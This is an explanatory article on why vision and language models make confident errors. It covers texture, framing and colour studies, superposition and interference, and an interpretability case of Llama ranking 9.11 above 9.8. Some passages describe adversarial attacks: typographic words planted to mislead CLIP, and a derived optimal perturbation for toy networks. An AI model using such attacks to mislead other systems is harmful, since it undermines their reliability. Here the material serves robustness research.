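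To find out what in the shark caused the error, Lau and colleagues swapped random patches inside the box, three swaps at a time, until the outline was barely recognisable. The detector still labelled it an aeroplane. Over the whole set, repeated shuffling reduced confidence only modestly. They conclude that detectors rely on local texture and small parts of objects. The experiment is good evidence against reliance on overall shape, but it can't separate the effect of texture from that of parts. A shark's fin resembles an aeroplane's tail, and it can still be recognisable after being moved elsewhere in the box.

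The shark is also a doubtful natural adversarial example in the narrower sense, because COCO has no category for fish. EfficientDet-D7 had no correct label for it and should have reported nothing. When Lau and colleagues stopped counting detections of such unlearned objects as errors, EfficientDet-D7's score rose to 26.6, recovering about a third of the loss. The remaining two thirds involve objects it had trained on.

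The missing category also left COCO with few underwater photographs, because the people who built it searched for pictures of their 80 categories. Lau and colleagues compared image embeddings and found that the detector's errors clustered in regions of embedding space where COCO has few pictures. In one cluster the detector had labelled fish as birds, and in another it had labelled insects as umbrellas.

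### Texture

The idea that image models rely more on texture than on shape comes from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They used pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly labelled such a picture "cat", while convolutional networks mostly labelled it "elephant". These pictures are artificial and full of texture, so they may exaggerate how much this bias matters in ordinary photographs.

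Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to measure it in real ones. They gave ResNet-50 about 363,000 synthetic pictures of 56 textures, with no objects in them, and recorded which object label each received. Grids became window screens and waffled surfaces became waffle irons. More than 25,000 of the pictures got an object label with over 96 per cent confidence. For a texture *i* and an object *j*, the strength of the association is

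*A*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢⱼ · *q*ᵢⱼ · (1 − *H*ᵢ) · (1 − *H*ⱼ)

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of texture *i*'s pictures that the network labels *j*, and *q*ᵢⱼ is the share of all texture pictures labelled *j* that show texture *i*. The entropy *H*ᵢ measures how widely texture *i*'s pictures are spread across labels, and *H*ⱼ measures how widely the pictures labelled *j* are spread across textures. A wider spread in either lowers the score.

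To identify the texture in a real photograph, Hoak and colleagues compared the network's output probabilities for the photograph with each texture's association scores and chose the texture with the closest match. In more than 90 per cent of ImageNet-A pictures, this texture differed from the one most common in ordinary photographs of the true class. In up to 60 per cent, it matched the texture typical of the wrong label. They conclude that natural adversarial examples are a consequence of texture bias.

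The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion, because the method infers the texture from the network's answer. Suppose a butterfly's outline leads ResNet-50 to call it a honeycomb. The network's output then puts most of the probability on "honeycomb", so the closest row belongs to whichever texture the network tends to call a honeycomb, and the method assigns that texture to the butterfly. An error with any cause would tend to produce the same mismatch. Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against human judgement, and people choosing among four options agreed 61 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. But that check used ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and agreement ranged from over 90 per cent for "hairy" to 13 per cent for "cobwebbed".

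Some of their examples are persuasive without the metric. For instance, photographs of unrelated things that ResNet-50 labels as honeycomb share a strikingly similar pattern. But the evidence lacks a test that changes the pattern in those photographs and leaves the object alone. The closest test changes the training images instead. Repainting them in the textures of artworks makes networks rely more on shape, but it barely raised accuracy on ImageNet-A. If texture were the main cause of the errors, one would expect a larger gain. However, Hoak and colleagues cite a different method that trains networks to use shape and texture together. It improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, so texture probably plays some part.

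### Colour

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of colour directly, but on only one picture. A classifier labelled it "banana" with high confidence, although it showed something else. When they altered the colours and kept the shape, texture and background the same, the classifier labelled the new versions correctly, so the original colour was necessary for that error. One picture chosen as an illustration cannot show how common such errors are. Measuring that would require recolouring a random sample of misclassified images, along with a sample of correctly classified ones to see how often a change of colour causes an error.

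### Framing

Before a classifier receives a photograph, standard software shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224-by-224-pixel square. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked how many errors depend on this step. They made 324 versions of each picture, zooming in or out to 36 scales at nine positions, and counted a picture as solvable if a network labelled any version correctly.

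By this measure AlexNet, from 2012, could solve 90 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 56 per cent in the standard framing. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that later networks may have improved partly by learning where to look, with little change in how well they describe what is there. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's score rose from 0.21 to 66.68 per cent. By chance alone, 324 independent guesses among 200 labels would include the right one about 80 per cent of the time. A network's guesses are not independent, since neighbouring crops look alike, but the comparison shows that a score based on the best of 324 attempts proves little.

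A second test is more informative because the model gets only one attempt at each picture. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A picture and kept the centre, without using the correct label to choose the crop. Chance accuracy is 0.5 per cent. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09 to 14.58 per cent, and that of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, rose from 9.64 to 24.69 per cent.

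Enlarging the centre of the image helps on ImageNet-A because the objects tend to be there. When Taesiri and colleagues allowed only crops from one position, the centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, compared with one to five points on most other test sets. A model could therefore improve its ImageNet-A score by zooming to the middle without getting any better at recognising unusual objects. Zooming in both removes background and enlarges the object, so its effect overlaps with that of the cropping study, and the two gains cannot be added together.

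The benefit is much smaller when a network has to find its own framing. Taesiri and colleagues adapted a method called MEMO, which takes 16 altered versions of a test picture, adjusts the network to make its combined prediction across them more confident, and then classifies the original. Using random zooms, ResNet-50 reached 1.31 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A. The accuracy of a better-trained version rose from 7.97 to 13.61 per cent.

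Enlarging the centre did not improve CLIP's accuracy, however, even on ImageNet-A, and Taesiri and colleagues note that CLIP performs poorly on tightly cropped objects. CLIP was trained on captioned web pictures and seems to need some of the background to recognise an object, so cutting the background away does not help every model.

### Written words

CLIP's training also produced an error specific to CLIP. Its designers trained it on 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with text. One network turns the picture into an embedding and another does the same for the text. Training makes the embeddings of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. Words visible in a picture presumably often appear in its caption too, so a network that can read them will match pictures to captions more accurately.

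In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a score of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a poodle with dollar signs added to the picture as a piggy bank. These results came from one of the smaller early versions of CLIP.

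*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, attributes these errors to text in the scene activating text-like features in the image network, which then compete with the visual evidence. CLIP picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. The apple and the note both contribute to a single image embedding, and no label on the list describes an apple with a note on it, so the chosen label can describe only one of them. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) adds that the word moves the embedding towards its meaning, and that a noticeable number of pictures get a wrong label other than the written word. A search only for errors that repeat the text would miss these cases.

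*SCAM* (2025) provides a controlled test of how written words in a scene affect a model's answers. Nine contributors used their own phones to photograph real scenes containing a word in their own handwriting. Each photograph has a clean version, which shows the same scene without the word, and a synthetic version, in which software adds the word. If a model answers differently for the handwritten and clean versions, the word is the likely cause.

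The misleading words in *SCAM*, and in the RTA-100 photographs used by the April 2026 audit, are attacks because people placed them there to mislead. If a brand name or shop sign that was already in the scene led a model to mislabel the object, the photograph would be a natural adversarial example, and the mechanism should be the same. Tests with planted words can't show how often that happens. Most signs and packets name the thing they are attached to, or something close to it, so incidental text may help CLIP more often than it hurts. The cases to look for are those where the text names something else, such as the label on a jar reused to hold screws. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* reports that developers have used CLIP in systems that detect unknown objects on roads and in systems that detect illegal outdoor advertising, both settings where text is common.

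### What remains after cropping

To measure the errors that remain after controlling for background and object size, Li and colleagues built a second set from their cropped pictures. They removed very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. They then trimmed the remaining 3,286 photographs so that each object filled about as much of the frame as is usual for its class in ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 scored 49.57 per cent on these, up from 35.48 per cent on the same pictures before trimming. Two people who had each first scored at least 90 per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures scored 79.5 and 76.7 per cent on a sample of 600.

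A gap of nearly 30 points remained, although selecting against ResNet-50 a second time probably widened it. The errors in this set resemble those in the original, apart from the ones due to background. ResNet-50 labeled a red fox as a flamingo and a chameleon as a lynx, perhaps because of their unusual poses, and it labeled a monarch butterfly under gauze as an apron.

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from 10,980 pictures, drawn from several test sets, that one version of CLIP got wrong at all 324 zooms. The best model they tested on it, a larger EfficientNet that takes pictures 800 pixels wide, scored 39 per cent. The set is of limited use for explaining natural errors because it includes sketches and artificially corrupted photographs, and Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7 per cent of its labels are wrong. Hardly any of it comes from ImageNet-A, because CLIP recognised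 98.45 per cent of those pictures at one zoom or another, leaving about 116 of the 7,500.

That last figure has the same weakness as ResNet-50's, but CLIP also scored 71.28 per cent on ImageNet-A in the standard framing, where no ImageNet-trained network in the study reached 10 per cent. CLIP was trained on far more images, and Taesiri and colleagues think this exposed it to more unusual poses and styles. It was also larger than the other networks, so the extra data may not fully explain its score. But the later encoders that score above 90 per cent were trained on even more images and needed no special cropping. Much of the error that Li and colleagues could not remove by cropping in 2021 therefore probably came from too little training data.

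A network fails to recognise a fox in an unfamiliar pose because its training included too few similar images, but this does not explain why it answers "flamingo", or why it labels an alligator a cliff in one picture and a squirrel in another. Experiments that change the background, texture, colour or framing do not explain these particular answers either. Finding their cause requires examining how the network represents the picture internally.

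## How features that share a representation interfere

Interference between features is one possible reason a network labels a red fox a flamingo. When a representation holds more features than dimensions (superposition), their directions overlap, so a feature that is present in the picture can produce a weak signal for one that is absent. A single false signal rarely changes the label, but several can add up to a wrong one.

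Suppose each feature *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ, a list of numbers whose squares sum to 1, and *x*ᵢ measures how active the feature is. The representation is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity: *h* = Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*w*ⱼ. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) cites substantial evidence for it, including experiments in which pushing a representation along one such direction changed a model's output in the expected way.

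To read how active feature *i* is, a later layer takes the dot product of *h* with *w*ᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Since *w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ = 1, this gives

*w*ᵢ · *h* = *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *x*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)

The first term is the feature's true activity, and the sum after it is *interference*. Every other active feature adds to the interference in proportion to the overlap *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Perpendicular directions have no overlap, but a space of *d* dimensions contains at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with at least one other.

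### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a very small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The result depended on how often the features were active. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

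Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Those two corners apart are at 144 degrees and overlap by −0.809. For simplicity, this example assumes that a feature has an activity of 1 when present and that a later layer reports any feature with a read-out above 0.5. The features are numbered around the pentagon, so the neighbours of feature 1 are 2 and 5.

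| Active features | Read-out of 1 | of 2 | of 3 | of 4 | of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.191 |
| 1, at activity 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.191 |

When only feature 2 is active, feature 1 gets a false signal of 0.309. This is below the threshold, so the layer correctly detects only feature 2. When features 2 and 5 are both active, each adds 0.309 to feature 1, and the total of 0.618 is above the threshold. Features 2 and 5 also lower each other's read-outs by 0.809, to 0.191, which is below the threshold. The layer therefore wrongly detects feature 1 and misses features 2 and 5.

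The last two rows of the table are identical because adding the directions of features 2 and 5 gives 0.618 times the direction of feature 1. A more complex later layer could not correct the error, because it would receive the same two numbers in both cases. Raising the threshold would stop the false report, but the layer would then miss feature 1 when it was really present at that strength.

These errors persist through training because the combinations that cause them are rare. If the five features occur independently, each in 10 per cent of inputs, about 92 per cent of inputs contain at most one feature and cause no error. The harmful case, exactly two features that are not neighbours, occurs in 3.6 per cent of inputs, or 1.1 per cent if each feature occurs in only 5 per cent. Sharing the representation causes these errors but lets the network represent five features instead of two.

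Real networks also have too few dimensions to give each feature its own, though they have many more than two. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, computes its 1,000 ImageNet scores from a representation of 512 numbers. Llama 3 8B, a language model, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) using 4,096 numbers. The overlaps can be much smaller than in a pentagon, because the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

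A rough calculation shows how much interference depends on which features are active. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.044, positively or negatively. If 20 features happen to be active, their contributions to an absent feature mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.2. If someone picks 20 features that all overlap positively with the absent one, the total is about 0.7. A detection threshold of 0.5 would therefore usually prevent a false detection when the features are active by chance, but not when they are chosen deliberately. Trained networks don't use random directions, but this difference helps explain why researchers have looked for interference mainly in deliberate attacks.

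### Attacks on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition makes a network easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, training 30 networks that each compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstructed them. The share of features active in a typical input ranged from a tenth to all of them. The attack moved each input by a tenth of the average input's length, in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error.

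Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them and were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. It may occur because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so false signals from several features cannot add up.

Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, so the networks were not all attacked under the same conditions. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training new networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features than networks trained normally on the same kind of inputs. In the pair the researchers examined most closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the normally trained network.

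Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which the right answer is known after any change to the input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right label is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to compress this evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing which class has the most evidence.

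When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Other researchers have since replicated the toy experiments using networks with two dimensions. Under attack, these networks still classified 100 per cent of inputs correctly with two classes, 79.5 per cent with four, 50.4 per cent with six and 18.7 per cent with eight. The original networks, trained for a quarter as long, lost accuracy under attack even faster as the number of classes grew. These results are the clearest evidence that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable.

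The best attack on such a network follows from a short derivation. To change the answer from class *j* to class *k*, an attacker has to raise the difference between the two scores, *z*ₖ − *z*ⱼ = (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · *h*. If *W* is the matrix that compresses the input, a perturbation δ changes *h* by *W*δ and the difference by δ · *W*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ). For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when

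δ ∝ *W*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ)

Evidence for any class *i* therefore changes roughly in proportion to *w*ᵢ · (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ). A perturbation can look like noise because it alters the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with *w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ, including classes unrelated to either *k* or *j*.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks from projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps like the one in the fast gradient sign method. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0 for random perturbations. This agreement is to be expected because the network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the score difference, and an attack that follows gradients almost has to match it. In the replication, attacks also matched the formula in networks without superposition, but those attacks failed.

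### Why attacks on one toy network work on another

The best attack depends only on the dot products between feature directions. Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves those products unchanged, so two networks whose features have the same arrangement are vulnerable to the same attacks, even if every number in their representations differs. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data from different random starting points.

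When features occurred independently, training could arrange the directions in almost any order, and only 5 per cent of attacks on one network worked on the other. When features occurred in linked pairs, 33 per cent of attacks transferred. In the last condition, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together. Almost every network then learned the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

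Stevinson and colleagues' explanation is that training keeps features apart if they often occur together, since those would interfere most often. The replication also found that more correlation meant more transfer, although its rates differed from the original ones. But when the network was very short of dimensions, features that occurred together moved towards a shared direction rather than apart.

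If real classifiers behave this way, networks trained on the same photographs should have similar overlaps between features and make similar mistakes. That could explain why ImageNet-A photographs that fool one network tend to fool others, but so could shortcuts that the networks share.

### Image classifiers

Researchers have to discover the features of a real network, because they don't choose them as they do in a toy network. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying the last layer of vision transformers, where each class has a known direction. They trained the networks on four datasets of small labelled photographs and inserted a narrow layer just before the last one to force the class directions to overlap.

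In one example, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. To measure how well such predictions hold in general, the researchers correlated the predicted and actual effects on every class except the original and target. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On a dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

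The high correlations come from unusual networks. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, while the ten-dimensional one managed 89.3 per cent. An attack also has few directions in which to move a two-dimensional representation, which by itself produces some of the correlation. Stevinson and colleagues then removed the narrow layer and instead increased weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Between the weakest and strongest penalties, the number of dimensions the representation effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between class directions therefore explains attacks well in networks forced to compress heavily, but much less well in networks with room for every class. Features in earlier layers may overlap more, but researchers would have to find those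 features before they could measure the overlap.

Researchers usually find the features in a representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the representation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction counts as a feature. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four versions of ResNet-18, one trained normally on ImageNet and three trained to resist increasingly large perturbations. With the same number of directions allowed per picture, the autoencoders rebuilt the more resistant networks' representations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because crowded features should be harder to separate.

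Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but training against perturbations may also cause a network to discard detail. This would confine its representations to fewer dimensions and make them easier to rebuild from a few directions. According to Stevinson and colleagues, though, a network that uses fewer dimensions has *more* interference, so the same result could indicate either more interference or less. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measurements on ResNet-18 are indirect, and that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and test the effect on its vulnerability.

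Their other measurement is easier to interpret. After the third of the network's four main blocks, attacked pictures activated two to four times as many features as clean ones. This would be expected if an attack nudges many features at once and their false signals activate further features in later layers. The measurement does not show that the extra features caused the wrong label.

### Overlaps that language models share

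In *Signal in the Noise* (2025), Gong, Lai and colleagues looked for interference in two small language models, GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M. Existing sparse autoencoders provided 32,768 features for each part of each layer. The language model GPT-4o-mini had written a short description of every feature, and the researchers used embeddings of these descriptions to judge how closely two features were related in meaning. They could then find pairs with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions.

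Researchers pushed the model's representation along one of two overlapping features and measured whether its prediction of the next word moved towards the other. It did, and it moved more when the overlap was larger. Some of this is true by definition, because adding a direction that overlaps with a second one adds a little of the second. But the experiment also shows that the unwanted signal survives the model's later layers and affects its output.

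Some of the overlapping pairs appeared in both models, including one that links place names to data types in programming languages and another that links Beethoven to expressions of frustration. Gong and colleagues had two other language models judge 459,229 shared pairs with large overlaps and unrelated descriptions, and at least one judge found a plausible connection in 27.7 per cent of them. Both rejected the Beethoven pair, although the researchers suggest his deafness could explain it. In another test, one judge had to decide which of two pairs was more related, a strongly overlapping pair or a weakly overlapping one whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3 per cent of the time. So some of these overlaps probably reflect real associations missing from the short descriptions, not just crowding.

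In the experiment closest to ordinary use, Gong and colleagues changed only the prompt, not the models' internals. They placed a snippet of text that strongly activates one feature before a prompt, and checked whether words belonging to the overlapping feature rose into the model's 30 most likely next tokens. They also tested larger models, using overlaps identified only in the two small models. In Llama-3.1-70B, place names rose into the top 30 in 28.2 per cent of cases, compared with 24.5 per cent after random snippets. For scientific words the figures were 48.2 and 42.2 per cent.

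These effects are small and uneven. In Gemma-2-9B, snippets chosen for their overlap with scientific words did about as well as random ones (20.4 against 20.2 per cent). In Pythia-70M, one of the two models the overlaps came from, they did worse than random ones (23.1 against 28.6 per cent). The results suggest that different language models share some overlaps and that ordinary text can trigger them. So far, though, it is hard to predict what a model will do from its overlaps.

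### Rival explanations

Gorton and Lewis chose their title in answer to a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain patterns that people do not perceive but that predict the label. In their view, a network that learns these patterns is doing what its training rewards, and a perturbation works by adding the imperceptible pattern of another class.

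To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed pictures until a network mislabelled them, then recorded the wrong labels as correct. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them did surprisingly well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The perturbations must therefore have contained information useful for recognising the classes they imitated. Gorton and Lewis reply that this fits their account too, because an attack that works through interference consists of features that are useful elsewhere. They may be right, but they did not test this, and Ilyas and colleagues have the simpler explanation.

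That explanation does not cover every attack. Also in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on pictures with these perturbations learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures, so at least some attacks exploit accidents of a particular network. However, Nakkiran had to search specifically for these perturbations because they did not arise by default.

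Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain attacks without referring to features at all. They start from the fact that classifiers make some mistakes when random noise is added to a picture. Suppose the noise changes each pixel value by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and the classifier then gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If its decision boundary is flat, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

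*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, *d* is about 0.23. The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula, but it does affect how far the noise moves the picture. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise of this strength typically moves it by 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. So a classifier that fails on one in a hundred random changes of size 5.54 must also fail on a well-chosen change less than a twentieth as large.

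Ford and colleagues measured several neural networks and found that most pictures lay close to the distance from the boundary that the formula predicts, even though the networks' boundaries are not flat. They conclude that errors caused by small perturbations need no special explanation once we know how often a network fails in noise. The same geometry may explain why Rozsa and colleagues could correct nearly three quarters of a network's mistakes with invisible changes. In a space with so many dimensions, most pictures lie near a boundary, including those the network misclassifies.

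The three accounts differ on when an error should transfer between networks. If attacks exploit interference, transfer should depend on how similarly two networks arrange their features, even when both have learned the same features equally well. If attacks exploit useful patterns that people can't see, an attack should transfer to any network that has learned the pattern, however it arranges its features. The account by Ford and colleagues concerns one network at a time. It implies transfer only where two networks fail in the same regions, and it doesn't explain why they would. The transfer results from the toy networks favour interference, but those networks had no imperceptible patterns to learn, so the experiment could not have supported the account based on such patterns.

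The three accounts can all be partly right. Ford and colleagues explain how close errors are, but not why a particular wrong label appears. The other two accounts concern what pushes a picture across the boundary, and they are compatible, since a network may well use imperceptible patterns and store them in overlapping directions. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

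### From attacks to ordinary photographs

Most of this evidence comes from computed perturbations or direct changes to a model's internals, so it may not apply to an unmodified picture of a fox. Stevinson and colleagues argue that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, while an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces.

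A network learns which features overlap from its training data, and the photographs in ImageNet-A differ markedly from ImageNet's. In the pentagon, two features that seldom occur together can cause an error when they do, and training does little to prevent errors from such rare pairs. A stingray out of the water could be one of these combinations. If so, interference should cause errors mostly in pictures of things that seldom appear together in the training photographs. This would fit the strange choice of wrong labels, because the absent feature that the network reports need not resemble anything in the picture.

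Results from adversarial training are evidence against the idea that interference causes many natural errors. If that idea is right, and if adversarial training reduces superposition, as Gorton and Lewis argue, then adversarially trained networks should make fewer of these errors. But they scored slightly lower than ordinary networks on ImageNet-A. Supporters of the interference account could answer that a network with less superposition also stores fewer features and may lack the one it needs to recognise the object. They could add that adversarial training protects against the worst combinations of features, which photographs don't usually contain. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the account harder to refute.

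Researchers could test directly whether interference causes such errors. They would take photographs that a network misreads, find the active features with a sparse autoencoder, and use the read-out equation to split the evidence for the wrong label into the activity of that label's own feature and the interference from the other features. They would then subtract only the interference and let the network finish its computation. If the label changed from "flamingo" to "fox", and removing an equally large random signal had no such effect, interference would have caused the error. If the flamingo feature's own activity were high, the network would have detected something in the picture that it associates with flamingos, and a shortcut would be the better explanation. The split would only be as reliable as the autoencoder, and Gong and colleagues cite work showing that two autoencoders trained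 on the same data can find different features.

In a second test, researchers would predict errors before looking for them. They would list pairs of features that both overlap strongly with a third, search a large collection for unmodified photographs that contain the pair but not the third, and count how often the network's output includes the third. The comparison group would be equally unusual photographs whose features do not overlap in this way. Repeating the count on a second network with a different arrangement of features would show whether the errors depend on the overlaps or on the photographs themselves. The closest existing evidence comes from a language model that ranks 9.11 above 9.8. It does better on the unaltered question when researchers silence neurons that seem unrelated to decimals.

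## Why a language model puts 9.11 above 9.8

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, often answers "9.11" when asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. This is a natural adversarial example in text, because the question is ordinary and the model reliably gets it wrong. Larger models made a similar mistake. In July 2024, after users pointed out the error on social media, The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all put 9.11 above 9.9.

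Llama's parameters are public, so researchers can look inside the model for the cause of the error. They have attributed it to stray associations with Bible verses and dates, the format of the prompt, and the way the model splits up and stores numbers.

### A written label for every neuron

The Bible verses were discovered with Monitor, a tool the research laboratory Transluce released in October 2024. Monitor shows which of Llama's *neurons* contributed to an answer and what each seems to detect. A neuron is a single number that the model recomputes at every token. Llama has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, far too many for people to label by hand.

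*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Transluce used other models to label Llama's neurons. They ran Llama over a large collection of chats and web pages and kept the excerpts on which each neuron was most active. For each neuron, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for the task wrote 25 short descriptions, each after reading 10 to 20 of these excerpts. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict how active the neuron would be at every token in new excerpts. The description whose predictions correlated best with the neuron's real activity became its label.

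The models' labels scored 0.61 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and descriptions written by people scored 0.55. The comparison slightly favors the models, because they made 25 attempts at each neuron and only the one that did best on this kind of score was kept.

A neuron's label describes what it responds to most strongly. Choi and colleagues warn that the neurons with the most influence on a particular answer are often active at a lower level, where the label may not apply. In the case of 9.11, a neuron that responds most strongly to "John 3:16" might also respond weakly to any two numbers with a punctuation mark between them, but its label would still mention only the Bible.

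To decide which neurons matter for an answer, Monitor computes an *attribution* for each one:

*A*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · ∂ log *p* / ∂*a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the neuron's activation and *p* is the probability of the output in question. The derivative measures how fast log *p* rises with the activation, so the product estimates how much log *p* would fall if the activation were zero. For example, an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.1 give an attribution of 0.2, so switching the neuron off should cut the probability by about 18 per cent. The estimate can be inaccurate because the derivative describes the effect of small changes, and switching a neuron off can be a large change.

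Another language model then reads the labels of the most important neurons, groups them by meaning, and flags the groups that seem out of place. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, it flagged the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, and falling objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, which matches the order in which the model wrongly puts 9.11 above 9.8.

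### Switching off the Bible verses

A suggestive label doesn't prove that a neuron caused the error, so Kevin Meng, Vincent Huang and colleagues, who built Monitor, tried switching neurons off. They tested Llama on 1,280 comparisons of decimals, and it got 55 per cent right. All of its errors came from pairs whose second number had more than one digit after the decimal point.

Switching off 500 neurons associated with Bible verses, about one in every 900, raised accuracy to 76 per cent. Switching off random sets of neurons left it between 54 and 57 per cent. With 1,280 comparisons, chance would shift accuracy by only a point or two in either direction, too little to explain the improvement. The best combination of groups reached 79 per cent according to the write-up's table, or 77 per cent according to its text.

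Meng and colleagues caution that they may have overfitted by choosing a set of neurons that happened to suit these comparisons. Switching off any highly active neurons might also have helped, whatever their labels. Their test with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because most randomly chosen neurons contribute little to a given answer. A fairer control would switch off 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions but have labels unrelated to verses, dates or numbers.

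The lopsided errors make the second worry more serious. A model that nearly always picks the wrong number from one kind of pair does worse than chance on those pairs, so an intervention that only scrambled its preference would raise its score. Suppose half of the pairs were easy ones that the model always got right. If it scored 55 per cent overall, it got 10 per cent of the hard half right. Guessing at random on that half would raise the total to 75 per cent. Accuracy on the hard pairs would have to rise well above 50 per cent to show that silencing the verse neurons restores the comparison of decimals, and doesn't just remove a bias towards the longer number.

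### The same question in another format

Less than a year later, Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, argued that the error depends on the prompt's format. He put the question about 9.8 and 9.11 to the same Llama model 1,000 times in each of three formats. The model was wrong every time when the letters "Q" and "A" marked the question and the answer, but right every time when the question was followed by just the word "Answer". In Llama's official chat format it was wrong in 95 per cent of runs, although the paper's introduction gives 100 per cent.

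The thousand runs add very little evidence. Sandoval set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. His confidence intervals treat the repeats as separate trials, but he tested only one question in three formats. Even so, if the wording around a question can reverse the answer, the model must be able to rank these two numbers correctly in some circumstances.

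Sandoval looked for the difference in the model's *attention*, the part of each layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer of Llama has 32 attention *heads*, which work in parallel, and each head computes its own weights for the earlier tokens. He recorded the attention output at one layer while the model was answering in the working format, then substituted it into a run in the failing format. This corrected the answer at layer 10 but not at layers 9 or 11. Copying in the opposite direction caused the wrong answer in the format that normally worked.

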